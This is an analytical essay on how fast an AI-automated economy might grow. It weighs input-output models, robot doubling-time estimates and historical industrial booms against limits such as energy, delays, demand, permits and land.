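The discount rate measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses its value as people get richer. With little impatience, people would reinvest nearly everything if θ were 1 and about half if it were 2. A survey of more than 200 economists gave an average θ of 1.35. Nobody has tested these preferences on people whose economy doubles every year or two, and Binder himself doubts that the formula is right for such a world.

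At these rates, construction would account for 19.5% of output instead of today's 4.7%, machinery for 17.1% instead of 1.1%, and metal production for 6.7% instead of 0.6%. Rougher data for other rich countries, not including China, give free-labour rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures are distorted.

### The first years after automation

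Today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to grow at the maximum rate, so it would first have to change its composition. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change with 71 sectors. The model computes which plants a planner would run and what the planner would build at every moment, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

Metals and machinery double within months, because their output is small compared with what a growing economy could put into them. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already large and need a lot of capital per unit of output. With plants running around the clock and no delays, utility output doubles in 2.4 years. Average delays of four to six months lengthen this to about four years. If half of all output goes to consumption and the delay is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and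 the second 2.3, by which time the economy has nearly the fastest-growing mix of industries. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

The four years depend heavily on round-the-clock operation. At present hours, utilities need 4.3 years even without any delay.

A simpler version shows why a small start might be enough. Let investors put a share f of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If it takes k units of capital to produce one unit of yearly output, total output doubles after

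time = ln(1 + gk/f) ÷ g

The doubling time depends on the investment share only through a logarithm. Binder finds that the economy doubles in about five years if it invests 13% of output, about what Americans now put into physical capital, and in about twelve years if it invests 0.1%. This version of the model assumes that the new sector can buy whatever it lacks from the old economy, so it faces no upstream bottlenecks until it is large.

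### Older and leaner methods

Binder also estimated how much faster the economy could grow by changing its methods without inventing anything. Removing whatever exists only for human staff, such as offices, canteens and driver's cabs, raises the emergency rate to 0.88, even after delays, if builders match the fastest construction times on record. Managing every plant as well as the best ones, building cheaper plants that wear out sooner, and using more robots with less specialised machinery would together bring it to about 1.3.

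Older methods could allow even faster growth. Manufacturers have spent seventy years replacing workers with machines, which saves wages but requires more capital per tonne of steel, so the maximum rate computed from American tables has more than halved since 1947. If robots make labour cheap, some of the old methods become attractive again. Binder let a computer choose the best methods for 97 products from five years spanning 1947 to 2017, and got rates of up to 1.8 a year when he combined this with most of the other changes. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

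These figures are much less certain than the first set. Binder used guesses by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for how far engineers could strip down each kind of plant, and no measurements support them. The 1947 result implies that American industry in the 1940s had more than twice today's potential on this measure, yet its steel capacity grew by about 11% during the whole war. The country still needed human workers and used most of the steel for weapons, so the war doesn't refute the calculation, but it does show that a high maximum can be a poor guide to what an economy will do.

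### Payback times, and why energy matters most

A sector's payback time is how long its plants must run to produce the amount of their own product needed to build them, including indirect use. In the two-sector example, building a tonne of yearly steel capacity takes 1.25 tonnes of steel in total, so steel has a payback time of 1.25 years. Growth can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so the limit here is 0.8 a year. The example economy's actual growth rate was only half that, because it also has to build machine factories, which contain steel too.

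Binder's payback times for American industry assume round-the-clock operation and leave out the capital that exists only for human staff.

| Sector | Payback with present energy (years) | Payback with solar power (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Electricity generation | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
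| *Maximum growth rate of the whole economy* | *1.15 a year* | *0.48 a year* |

American iron and steel mills would take about 18 days to produce the steel used to build them, so steelmaking needs very little of its own output to expand. The industry could not necessarily double that fast, since a mill also needs machines, power and a building. If Chinese mills took the same time to replace their own steel, growing by 22.6% a year from 2000 to 2005 would have used only about 1% of their output, leaving the rest for flats, bridges and cars. A lack of steel for new mills therefore probably didn't stop China from growing faster.

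With present fuels, energy has the longest payback times of any sector, but no single sector comes close to setting the limit on growth. Oil and gas alone would allow a growth rate of 9 per year, while the whole economy could grow at only 1.15 because it has to reproduce everything at once. Making energy free would raise that only to about 1.5. A solar farm takes as much electricity to build as it generates in 1.6 years, which caps growth at 0.64 per year, not far above the 0.48 for the whole economy running on solar power. If an automated economy gives up fossil fuels, power plants are likely to limit its growth before steel mills do.

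Future solar plants might need much less energy to build. Binder sketches very thin panels that would have to last only one year instead of 25, because in a fast-growing economy most panels would be new anyway. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre grid, they would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build them. Such a system could double in ten days to a month, including the time added by building the factories and by delays along the way. Nobody yet makes such panels on a large scale. The estimate also covers only energy, and Binder thinks complicated goods such as robots and chips might be harder to multiply quickly.

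### Modelled rates next to past booms

To compare these rates with the historical peaks, they have to be turned into ordinary yearly percentages.

| Case | Growth per year | Time to double (years) |
|---|---|---|
| World steel, 1958–68 | 6.9% | 10.4 |
| China, steel output, 2000–05 | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| World aluminium, 1933–43 | 30% | 2.6 |
| China, steel capacity, 2001–03 | 35% | 2.3 |
| United States, aluminium, 1939–43 | 54% | 1.6 |
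| United States, magnesium, 1939–43 | 172% | 0.7 |
| Model: energy, first doubling with delays | 19% | 4 |
| Model: current plant use, all deductions | 26% | 3.0 |
| Model: emergency use, all deductions | 38% | 2.2 |
| Model: emergency use, no consumption | 80% | 1.2 |

Some of the modelled growth rates are close to those of past booms. Energy would at first grow at 19% a year, about as fast as Japanese pig iron in the 1960s. If plants ran as much as they do now and some output were still consumed, the whole economy would grow at 26% a year, a little faster than Chinese steel from 2000 to 2005. Growth of 80% a year would be much faster than any boom in a large industry, and only small industries like magnesium have grown faster than that for several years in a row.

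The past booms all drew on a larger economy, whereas in the model, mines, railways, power stations, steel mills and machine factories all keep growing at the same pace without outside help. At 26 percent a year, the whole economy's output would grow tenfold in a decade. Japanese pig iron output, the fastest-growing of the ten-year national series, grew 5.6-fold.

Today's robots are the nearest thing to self-reproducing machines, and their number grows much more slowly than that of the model's robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, a separate analysis, notes that the world's robot population took six years to double most recently. It tentatively estimates that doubling would take about one year with present technology and plenty of AI labour. But the six-year figure mostly reflects demand, because factories have bought only as many robots as they could use alongside human workers.

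### Where the calculation could go wrong

The tables record dollars instead of tonnes. This wouldn't affect the eigenvalue if each sector made a single product at a single price, because the eigenvalue doesn't depend on the units used for each product. But a real sector can include both cheap reinforcing bar and expensive alloys, and the table treats every customer as buying the average mix. The figures for capital are even rougher. Binder's model has 398 sectors, but he has capital figures for only about 70 groups of industries and gives each sector the average of its group. In his model, an aluminium smelter, a foundry and a steel mill therefore all need the same amount of capital per dollar of output.

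He also values capital after depreciation. If an old mill has lost half its value but still makes as much steel, a new one to replace it would take twice the capital shown in the table. In an economy that doubles every year, almost all plants are new, so this would make the computed rate too high. But new plants can also be better than the average old one, which would bias the rate downward.

Jiangsu Tieben's planned steelworks provides a crude check on the model. It was to cost $1.27 billion for 8.4 million tonnes of yearly capacity, or about $150 per tonne. Assuming steel sold for $400 a tonne, the works would have cost less than five months' sales at full output. This supports the model's low estimate of the capital steelmaking needs relative to its output. However, the project's cost excludes the mines, railways and power stations that the model has to include.

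A bigger problem is that the model assumes a planner with perfect foresight. To keep growing at 0.59 a year with mines that take five years to open, the planner has to start enough mines today to supply an economy 19 times as large, and in the model it does. Raising the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines twentyfold, which has a similar effect to such a delay, lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75. In the copper boom after 2003, mine output grew by 2.8% a year. A planner with perfect foresight would have started new mines in the 1990s, when copper prices gave investors no reason to. Binder similarly leaves queues out of his delays. That is right for steady growth that everybody expects, but turbine buyers in 2026 did have to queue.

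The models leave out skills, sites and permits, or allow very little time for them. Land isn't a product, so it doesn't appear in the tables. For the faster estimates, Binder removes all time spent on permits and cuts construction to the shortest times anyone has achieved. He assumes that robots arrive fully trained. That may be fair for skills that software can copy between machines, but someone still has to get each new kind of plant working. Kaiser's magnesium plant at one point produced only about a third of what he had planned. If every new plant in the two-sector example produced only a third of its planned output, growth would drop from 40% to 7%. A milder setback is more likely. Field estimates that American manufacturing became almost a fifth less productive between 1941 and 1945. A productivity loss of that size in the example, with plants needing 25% more of everything per unit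 of output, would cut growth to 28%.

Running plants day and night won't help every industry equally either, because blast furnaces, cement kilns and aluminium smelters already run around the clock. Most of the gain would have to come from machine shops and building sites. Construction is the largest sector in the fastest-growing mix, and American builders now work about 40 hours a week, so the top column of Binder's table relies on building sites working around the clock too.

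Even a model with hundreds of sectors can hide a bottleneck, as Hunter's six-sector Soviet model could. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complicated and slow to expand, and more money might not speed it up. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital required, and that a larger industry could make up for long lead times. He admitted that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck and that he hadn't looked into this in detail. His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because an industry's share of capital in dollars measures how much it costs, not how fast it can expand, as the shortage of turbine forgings shows. Other readers pointed out that four hours of battery storage are far too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed.

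Another reader asked who would buy all the output. People replied that rulers or companies could want it for an arms race, or to remake the world to suit an ideology. The model assumes that each industry sells only to the other growing industries. Soviet planners could impose this assumption by decree, but shareholders in mining companies rejected it after 2012. The objection is therefore about whether anyone would choose this path, not about the arithmetic. Vasco Grilo made much the same point when he reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He thought that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but had said very little about how likely it was.

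### No test against a real boom

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares its results with those for other countries and from other forecasters, but not with a real boom. Older evidence for input-output methods is encouraging but concerns an easier question. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Leontief was calculating the steel needed for a given final demand in an economy growing at an ordinary pace. Good coefficients are enough for that, but estimating a maximum growth rate also requires the coefficients to hold while every industry hires, builds and changes its products as fast as it can.

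Hunter's model of the first Soviet five-year plan comes closer, because it too limited each sector's output by its capital and allowed for construction delays. But forced collectivisation and famine disrupted the economy so badly that the plan's failure is weak evidence about the coefficients.

China from 2000 to 2005 would be a better test, because its steel boom was real and its builders were competent. A researcher would run the model on Chinese tables of purchases and capital from before the boom, treat labour as available but not free, and enter the amount China actually invested. If the model predicted much faster growth than China achieved in sectors short of capacity, such as electricity, its coefficients would be too optimistic. Close agreement would be the first direct evidence that they are accurate in a fast expansion. When a reader asked about China, Binder replied that he couldn't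 find reliable data, though he expected a somewhat higher rate than in the United States because Chinese industry uses more labour.

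## From past peaks to an automated economy: does the inference hold?

Nobody has tested the models of an automated economy on a real boom, so a sceptic may prefer to trust the record. At their fastest, large industries have grown by 20% or 30% a year, and on that evidence a whole economy growing at 80% looks unlikely. People who expect such growth can answer in four steps:

1. Buyers and investors set the pace of past material booms, and physical limits did not.
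2. The owners of a self-reinvesting economy would want all the capital goods it could make.
3. Such an economy could physically expand much faster than any past boom.
4. The peaks on record therefore don't limit how fast it could grow.

The conclusion depends only on the claim that demand limited past booms, since growth below a physical limit doesn't show where the limit is. This only removes an objection to predictions of fast growth. Anyone who makes such a prediction also has to show that owners would want that growth and that mines, power stations and factories could deliver it.

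### Did buyers set the pace of past booms?

Demand limited output in some past booms, but the claim that it did so in general is too strong. Chinese steel mills were short of orders by late 2005, but they had run close to full capacity in 2001 and 2002, and copper mines could not meet demand for years after 2003.

The inference holds up better as a statement about how fast people built new plants. American steelmakers argued against new furnaces in 1940, and that choice contributed more to the steel shortage two years later than any limit on builders did. The Soviet Union is harder to explain this way. Its planners wanted as much steel as they could get, but shortages of food, rail capacity and skilled workers held output growth to 17% a year between 1928 and 1937. For planned economies, a forecaster has to argue that automation would ease such limits.

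A shortage of workers may also explain some of the weak demand in market economies. Binder argues that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If steelmakers' customers buy less steel partly because they lack workers, robots would increase the demand for steel as well as the supply.

Whole economies have grown more slowly than single industries. A forum post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, gives two of the broadest examples of peak growth. South Korea's physical capital grew about 13.2% a year at the height of its boom, and China's electricity output grew 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. The writer, an engineer, doubts that these rates are a limit, arguing that complicated equipment such as an MRI scanner is expensive mainly because of the skilled labour needed to build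 both it and the machines that make it. If that labour were nearly free, a country could build much more capital for the same money. This argument is more convincing for scanners than for steel and cement, where ore, fuel and plant make up much of the cost.

### How fast robots might multiply

The research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates the doubling time of robots in two ways. Both estimates assume today's machines and plenty of AI to run them.

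One method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the note). If all of that added value took the form of new factories and machines, it would match the existing stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then roughly adjust this estimate. Labour makes up about half of the cost of new capital, but they expect robots to cost less than human workers, and factories without people to run day and night. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. They conclude that robots could double in about a year or less.

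Manufacturers also buy ore, electricity and transport from industries whose capital this calculation leaves out. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts American output at about $20 trillion in 2019 and the capital stock at $70 trillion. Dividing capital by output gives three and a half years instead of two. That capital stock includes houses, which robots don't need, so the right figure is probably in between. New factories can help build the next ones, which shortens both estimates, while wear lengthens them.

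The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was as productive as the best workers would replace six average workers and earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast. A robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the maker would have to recover the cost in one year, so this part of the price would rise tenfold. New factories would also have to be built in weeks instead of a year or two. Both problems become mild at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They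 then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They give this method less weight than the other.

Yet the same appendix ends with an expected doubling time of "a few years". Doubling every three years means growth of 26% a year, compared with 100% for doubling every year. At the slower rate, no single industry would grow much faster than in past booms, though all of them would grow at the same time.

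MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach similar figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They note that new power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build. If a group of automated factories could build an equivalent group in two years, and three quarters of them worked on new factories, their number would grow 32% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. They also estimate that a $100,000 robot could replace $250,000 of labour a year and cost $25,000 to run, a return of more than 200%.

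A return based on today's wages indicates how eager the first buyers would be, but not how fast robots could copy themselves. If there were so many robots that the price of manual work fell by 90%, each robot would earn $25,000 a year, which would only cover its running costs. Robots would probably also become cheaper, since other robots would make them, but nobody can work out the result from present wages. The comparison of factories with their output is a better guide, and an input-output model is better still because it includes the mines and power stations.

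Davidson and Hadshar also expect a boom before robots take over physical work, when AI would direct human workers. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and another two from office staff moving into manual jobs. This is hard to believe for bulk materials, because a blast furnace already runs day and night and better instructions to its crew won't make it produce ten times as much iron.

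For the longer run, both papers use biology to estimate the fastest possible growth. Fruit fly populations can double within days, and rat populations in about six weeks. This is good evidence that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but flies and rats find their food ready to eat, while an industrial economy has to mine and smelt its materials.

### How much delays matter

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. To see whether slow construction could prevent it, they assume that investment turns into working capital gradually. Their equations lead to a simple rule:

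growth rate = growth rate without delays ÷ (1 + growth rate × average delay)

As in the input-output models, the growth rate appears on both sides and the rates compound continuously.

| Average delay (years) | Growth if 0.30 without delays | Growth if 0.67 without delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In their example, delays cut growth to about 60% of its undelayed rate, a loss they think is small enough to ignore beside their other uncertainties. This matches an average delay of a year and a half in the right-hand column. With an average delay of three years, growth halves, and the economy doubles every two years instead of every year. If every project took exactly three years, so that nothing opened early, growth would fall further, to 0.28. Delays can therefore bring the forecast down to roughly the fastest rates on record,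 though they don't rule out explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue from past growth. China's economy grew about 10% a year for a long time and about 15% in its best years, so 30% would be only double the best rate, and AI could help with the building. They think it unlikely (a 10% to 33% chance) that shortages of land, energy or capital would block explosive growth. If AI can do nearly all human work, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

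### Past maxima as a guide to what is feasible

Researchers who study climate scenarios usually draw the opposite inference from history. They find the fastest past growth of energy technologies and doubt any scenario that requires faster growth. Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell published an early version of this argument in *Nature* in 2009. According to Shell's *Growing pains* (2009), they looked at the fastest that people had ever built up new energy sources after critics complained that emissions took too long to start falling in Blueprints, the greener of Shell's two scenarios.

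Slides hosted by the National Academies summarise two proposed "laws" of how new energy sources grow. Under the first, a new source grows about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. Under the second, it then adds roughly the same amount each year until it settles at its market share.

According to the slides, the slowdown happens because industry will avoid overcapacity and be reluctant to retire old plant. Suppose the world will eventually want 300 gigawatts of some kind of power station, and each station lasts 30 years. Once all are built, buyers need only 10 gigawatts a year as replacements. Factories that could make 60 gigawatts a year would supply the full 300 in five years and then be five-sixths idle, so no sensible owner would build them. The limit is expected demand, and this limit would disappear if total energy use doubled every year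 or two.

*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) measured how fast individual countries had expanded these sources. It assumed that growth follows an S-curve, as the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* explains: slow at first, fastest at the midpoint, and slower again as the market fills. At the fastest point, a typical country added onshore wind equal to 0.8% of its electricity supply each year, and solar equal to 0.6%. In half of the scenarios that hold warming to 1.5°C, the whole world had to add more than 1.3% a year for wind and 1.4% for solar. Countries that started later had not reached higher peak rates, so experience elsewhere didn't seem to raise them.

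In Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp said there may be "natural limits" to how fast wind and solar can expand. But the same article suggests that India and China could speed up by making renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, through subsidies, taxes and help with grid connections, which would mean that their current rates are not a physical maximum.

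Adrian Odenweller and colleagues applied the method in 2022 to electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity. If electrolysers spread as fast as wind and solar had, hydrogen made this way would probably supply less than 1% of the world's final energy until 2035. They also modelled much faster growth, based on emergencies such as wartime mobilisation. In effect, they used the historical record to set one limit on growth in ordinary times and a higher one in emergencies.

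Solar power has since grown faster than the usual limits. According to the research group Ember, the world generated about 470 terawatt-hours more solar electricity in 2024 than in 2023. That increase equaled 1.5% of the world's electricity, more than double the typical national peak that Cherp and colleagues had found. China's increase equaled about 2.5% of its own supply. Solar had by then passed 1% of world energy, the point at which Kramer and Haigh expected growth to become linear, yet its annual increase was about 50% larger than in 2023.

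The older findings were partly right. Solar output grew 29% in 2024, close to the 26% of the early phase, and wind added only about 0.6% of world supply. Solar panels are small and mass-produced, so they may be a poor guide to steelworks or mines. Even so, a supposed ceiling on solar held for only about three years, and demand was still the limit after solar passed it. The International Energy Agency expected the world's factories to be able to make more than 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year by the end of 2024, over twice what buyers were likely to install.

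Past peaks help predict what people will do when prices and policies stay roughly the same, but they are much weaker evidence of what builders could do if buyers wanted far more. An automated economy would change incentives as well as technology, so comparing its forecast growth with past peaks can make that growth look surprising but can't show that it is impossible.

### Who would buy the output?

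Today people ultimately pay for nearly everything industry makes. A steelworks sells to a machine maker, which sells to a car factory, which needs drivers who want cars. Owners will stop building car factories once nobody wants another car, however fast robots can build them.

Binder's answer is that people want far more than they have. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries. But Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and so grow tenfold (3.3 doublings) in about five and a half years. Demand is therefore large enough for a bigger boom than any before, though the boom may be short. If robots push down wages, many people may be unable to pay, and the buyers would have to be the machines' owners, governments, or people whom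 governments support.

Demand for steel can rise before demand for cars does. If people want as many cars as possible in ten years, the best way to supply them is to spend most of the decade building mines, mills and machine factories, and switch to making cars near the end. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) relies on this result, which economists call the turnpike theorem because the best route for a long drive is mostly motorway, whatever the destination.

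A planner can follow that path without worrying about a collapse in orders. Private owners would know that orders for new machine factories would collapse when the switch came, as orders for magnesium did in 1944, and some would stop building years earlier. They would worry less if plants paid for themselves quickly. An owner who expects a slump in five years can ignore it if his robots earn back their cost in six months, but not if he is planning a steelworks that takes three years to build.

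Growth can also be fast without people reinvesting nearly everything. In Part 2, electricity output doubles in under six years even if 80% of output goes to consumption. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the transition, because the industries that make capital goods cannot yet absorb that much investment. In the first years, supply would be the limit even if owners were much less keen to expand than the argument assumes.

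Rivalry between countries could keep demand growing after consumers have enough, and Part 2 gives military build-up as a reason countries might invest a very large share of output. This makes unlimited demand plausible in some futures, but not the normal result of automation. A treaty or a lasting peace would weaken demand from this source.

### Idle plants, spare workers and imports

Past booms began with advantages that a worldwide automated boom would soon use up. American steelmakers restarted idle furnaces in 1941, Soviet factories hired peasants, and China's mills imported much of their ore. Binder expects an automated boom to start in a similar way, with investors bidding up the price of machinery, idle factories restarting, and perhaps more people taking factory jobs for a while.

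Suppose a quarter of the world's steel capacity is idle, close to the figure for 2025, and output begins to double every year. Mills start at 75% of capacity, so output can grow by a third before they are full:

time = log₂(100 ÷ 75) = 0.415 years, or five months

If repairs keep mills from running above 95% of their nominal capacity, the slack lasts only four months. An upstream mine or railway that starts at 90% of capacity would reach full capacity even sooner, in less than two months, and would then limit the mills' output.

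After that, new mills and mines have to keep pace. By the end of the first year, steel output would have risen from 1,849 to about 3,700 million tonnes. Capacity was 2,445 million tonnes at the start, so builders would have to open another 1,250 million tonnes, more than China has today, in about seven months. In all of 2003, near the height of its boom, China added 82 million tonnes.

Those mills would have to be under construction long before the slack ran out. The last two columns of the table show how much capacity must be under construction at any moment, compared with the capacity already working, if mills take two years to build and mines four.

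| Growth of output per year | Time until the idle quarter is in use | Mills under construction | Mines under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 51 months | 14% | 31% |
| 23% | 17 months | 51% | 129% |
| 30% | 13 months | 69% | 186% |
| 100% | 5 months | 300% | 1,500% |

If a mine takes four years to build and steel output grows 7% a year, close to the rate in the world's best decade since 1950, one mine needs to be under construction for every three in operation. If output doubles every year, fifteen need to be under construction for every one in operation. That is hardly possible, so growth at this pace depends on building mines much faster, needing less new ore, or both. The economy could also divert steel from cars and apartments to new plants, as the Americans did during the war, but only once.

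Imports complicate the comparison with history more than they complicate the forecasts. Part 2 keeps net exports at their present level, so domestic industry has to supply every additional mill and power station in the model. But the past peaks of single countries depended on imports, so even a sceptic who accepts past peaks as a ceiling should not apply China's 23% to the whole world.

### Faster building costs more

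Builders can usually finish earlier if they pay for night shifts, spare equipment and having their parts made ahead of other orders. Rushing uses up labour and materials that could have gone into other plants, so it doesn't always increase growth.

The value of finishing a plant sooner depends on how fast the economy is growing. If everything grows 3% a year, finishing a year early is worth about 3% of the plant's cost. If everything doubles each year, it is worth paying up to twice as much, because the plant could produce another like it in the year gained. The delay formula for the input-output models gives the same answer. An economy that would grow at a rate of 0.8 a year without delays grows at 0.38 with a two-year delay, and it would gain from cutting the delay to one year as long as this added less than about 46% to the cost of plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* makes the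 related point that effective interest rates would rise sharply, so an owner with money tied up in a half-built factory would lose much more than today.

But spending more doesn't always speed up production. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories about fifty times faster than now, and they doubt that present technology allows this at any price. When a part is scarce, as rotor forgings for gas turbines are, paying extra mostly moves a buyer ahead of others in the queue.

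### Land, permits and public consent

Robots can't make more land, but most habitable land has not been built on. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres that Erdil and Besiroglu count as habitable, so the built-up area could grow more than sixtyfold. They also estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use. An economy that doubled every year would grow sixtyfold in about six years, so it could reach even these limits quickly, but by then it would have outgrown every boom on record.

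Land can also become less important. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on Britain's Industrial Revolution, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750. Land rents stayed almost flat, most likely because coal had replaced wood and other fuels grown on land. If the economy had still depended on those fuels, this growth should have made land much more expensive. Solar power would make land more important again, because panels need a lot of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times today's energy, but would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper. Reserves, known resources and estimated undiscovered deposits total 6.6 billion tonnes. They suggest extracting copper from poorer rock or replacing it with other materials.

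They are less worried about minerals in general, partly because prices seem to depend more on demand than on supply shocks. That is a weak reason, because a price that follows demand can be a sign of tight supply, as it was for copper after 2003. Their stronger reason is that extraction methods have so far improved along with demand.

Permits are a separate problem, because they depend on courts, officials and neighbours. AI could write an environmental assessment in an afternoon, but people would still have to read it, raise any objections and decide. If a government now approves a thousand industrial plants a year and the economy doubles every year, it will have to approve 32,000 a year after five years, or approve much bigger ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow permits would become extremely costly, and that one country that waived permits would soon have most of the world's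 industry. Their arithmetic is right, since a country with 5% of world output that doubled every year while the others stood still would match all of them together in a little over four years.

Erdil and Besiroglu add a historical example. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up. This is good evidence that a state can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about mines, because a copper deposit can't be moved to a country with looser rules. A permissive country without enough ore would have to buy it from countries that still held hearings on new mines, or take it by force. Consent can also matter after a mine is approved, because the approval can bring down the government that gave it.

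### Which limits automated labour would remove

| Limit | Where it mattered | With automated labour |
|---|---|---|
| Too few workers | United States, 1943–44 | Gone once there are enough robots |
| Food for industrial workers | China, 1959–61 | Gone, though robots need electricity |
| Skills | Village furnaces in China; the Permanente magnesium works | Mostly gone for known processes, but new kinds of plant still need trial and error |
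| Railways, ore and power | Soviet Union, early 1930s | Still there, though robots can build more |
| Construction time | Mines and steelworks everywhere | Shorter, because crews can work day and night |
| Fear of a slump | American steel, 1940–41; mining after 2012 | Still there wherever private owners decide |
| Permits and consent | New mines | Still there unless governments change the rules |

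Automation would do most to ease the limits that stopped the planned economies, and least to ease those that made private investors cautious. Soviet growth is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what determined planners could achieve with robots, because Soviet planners had to feed and train millions of people. But in a market economy, the same robots could sit idle if the owners of mines and forges expected the boom to end.

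Electricity would take over much of the role that food played in China, because robots that do workers' jobs need power. Power stations multiply slowly in Binder's model, so an economy could have more robots than it could power, much as China had more workers than it could feed. But robots can build power stations, whereas taking people off the farms in 1958 reduced the harvest.

Automation also doesn't have to be complete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short again. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output could rise a hundredfold even with a tenth of tasks left to people, provided that cheap automated goods can partly replace the scarce human work. Both results assume that people can learn the remaining jobs, and neither shows how long the change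 would take.

One of those jobs may be deciding what to build. A commenter on the forum post about speed limits said that people who keep control of the economy will want to judge what is useful and choose what comes next, and that this may take more work than forecasters expect. Robots might build a steelworks in six months, but the owners would still have to choose a site, agree on what it should make and find out whether it was worth having. They could leave all of that to AI, so growth would depend partly on how much control they were willing to give up.
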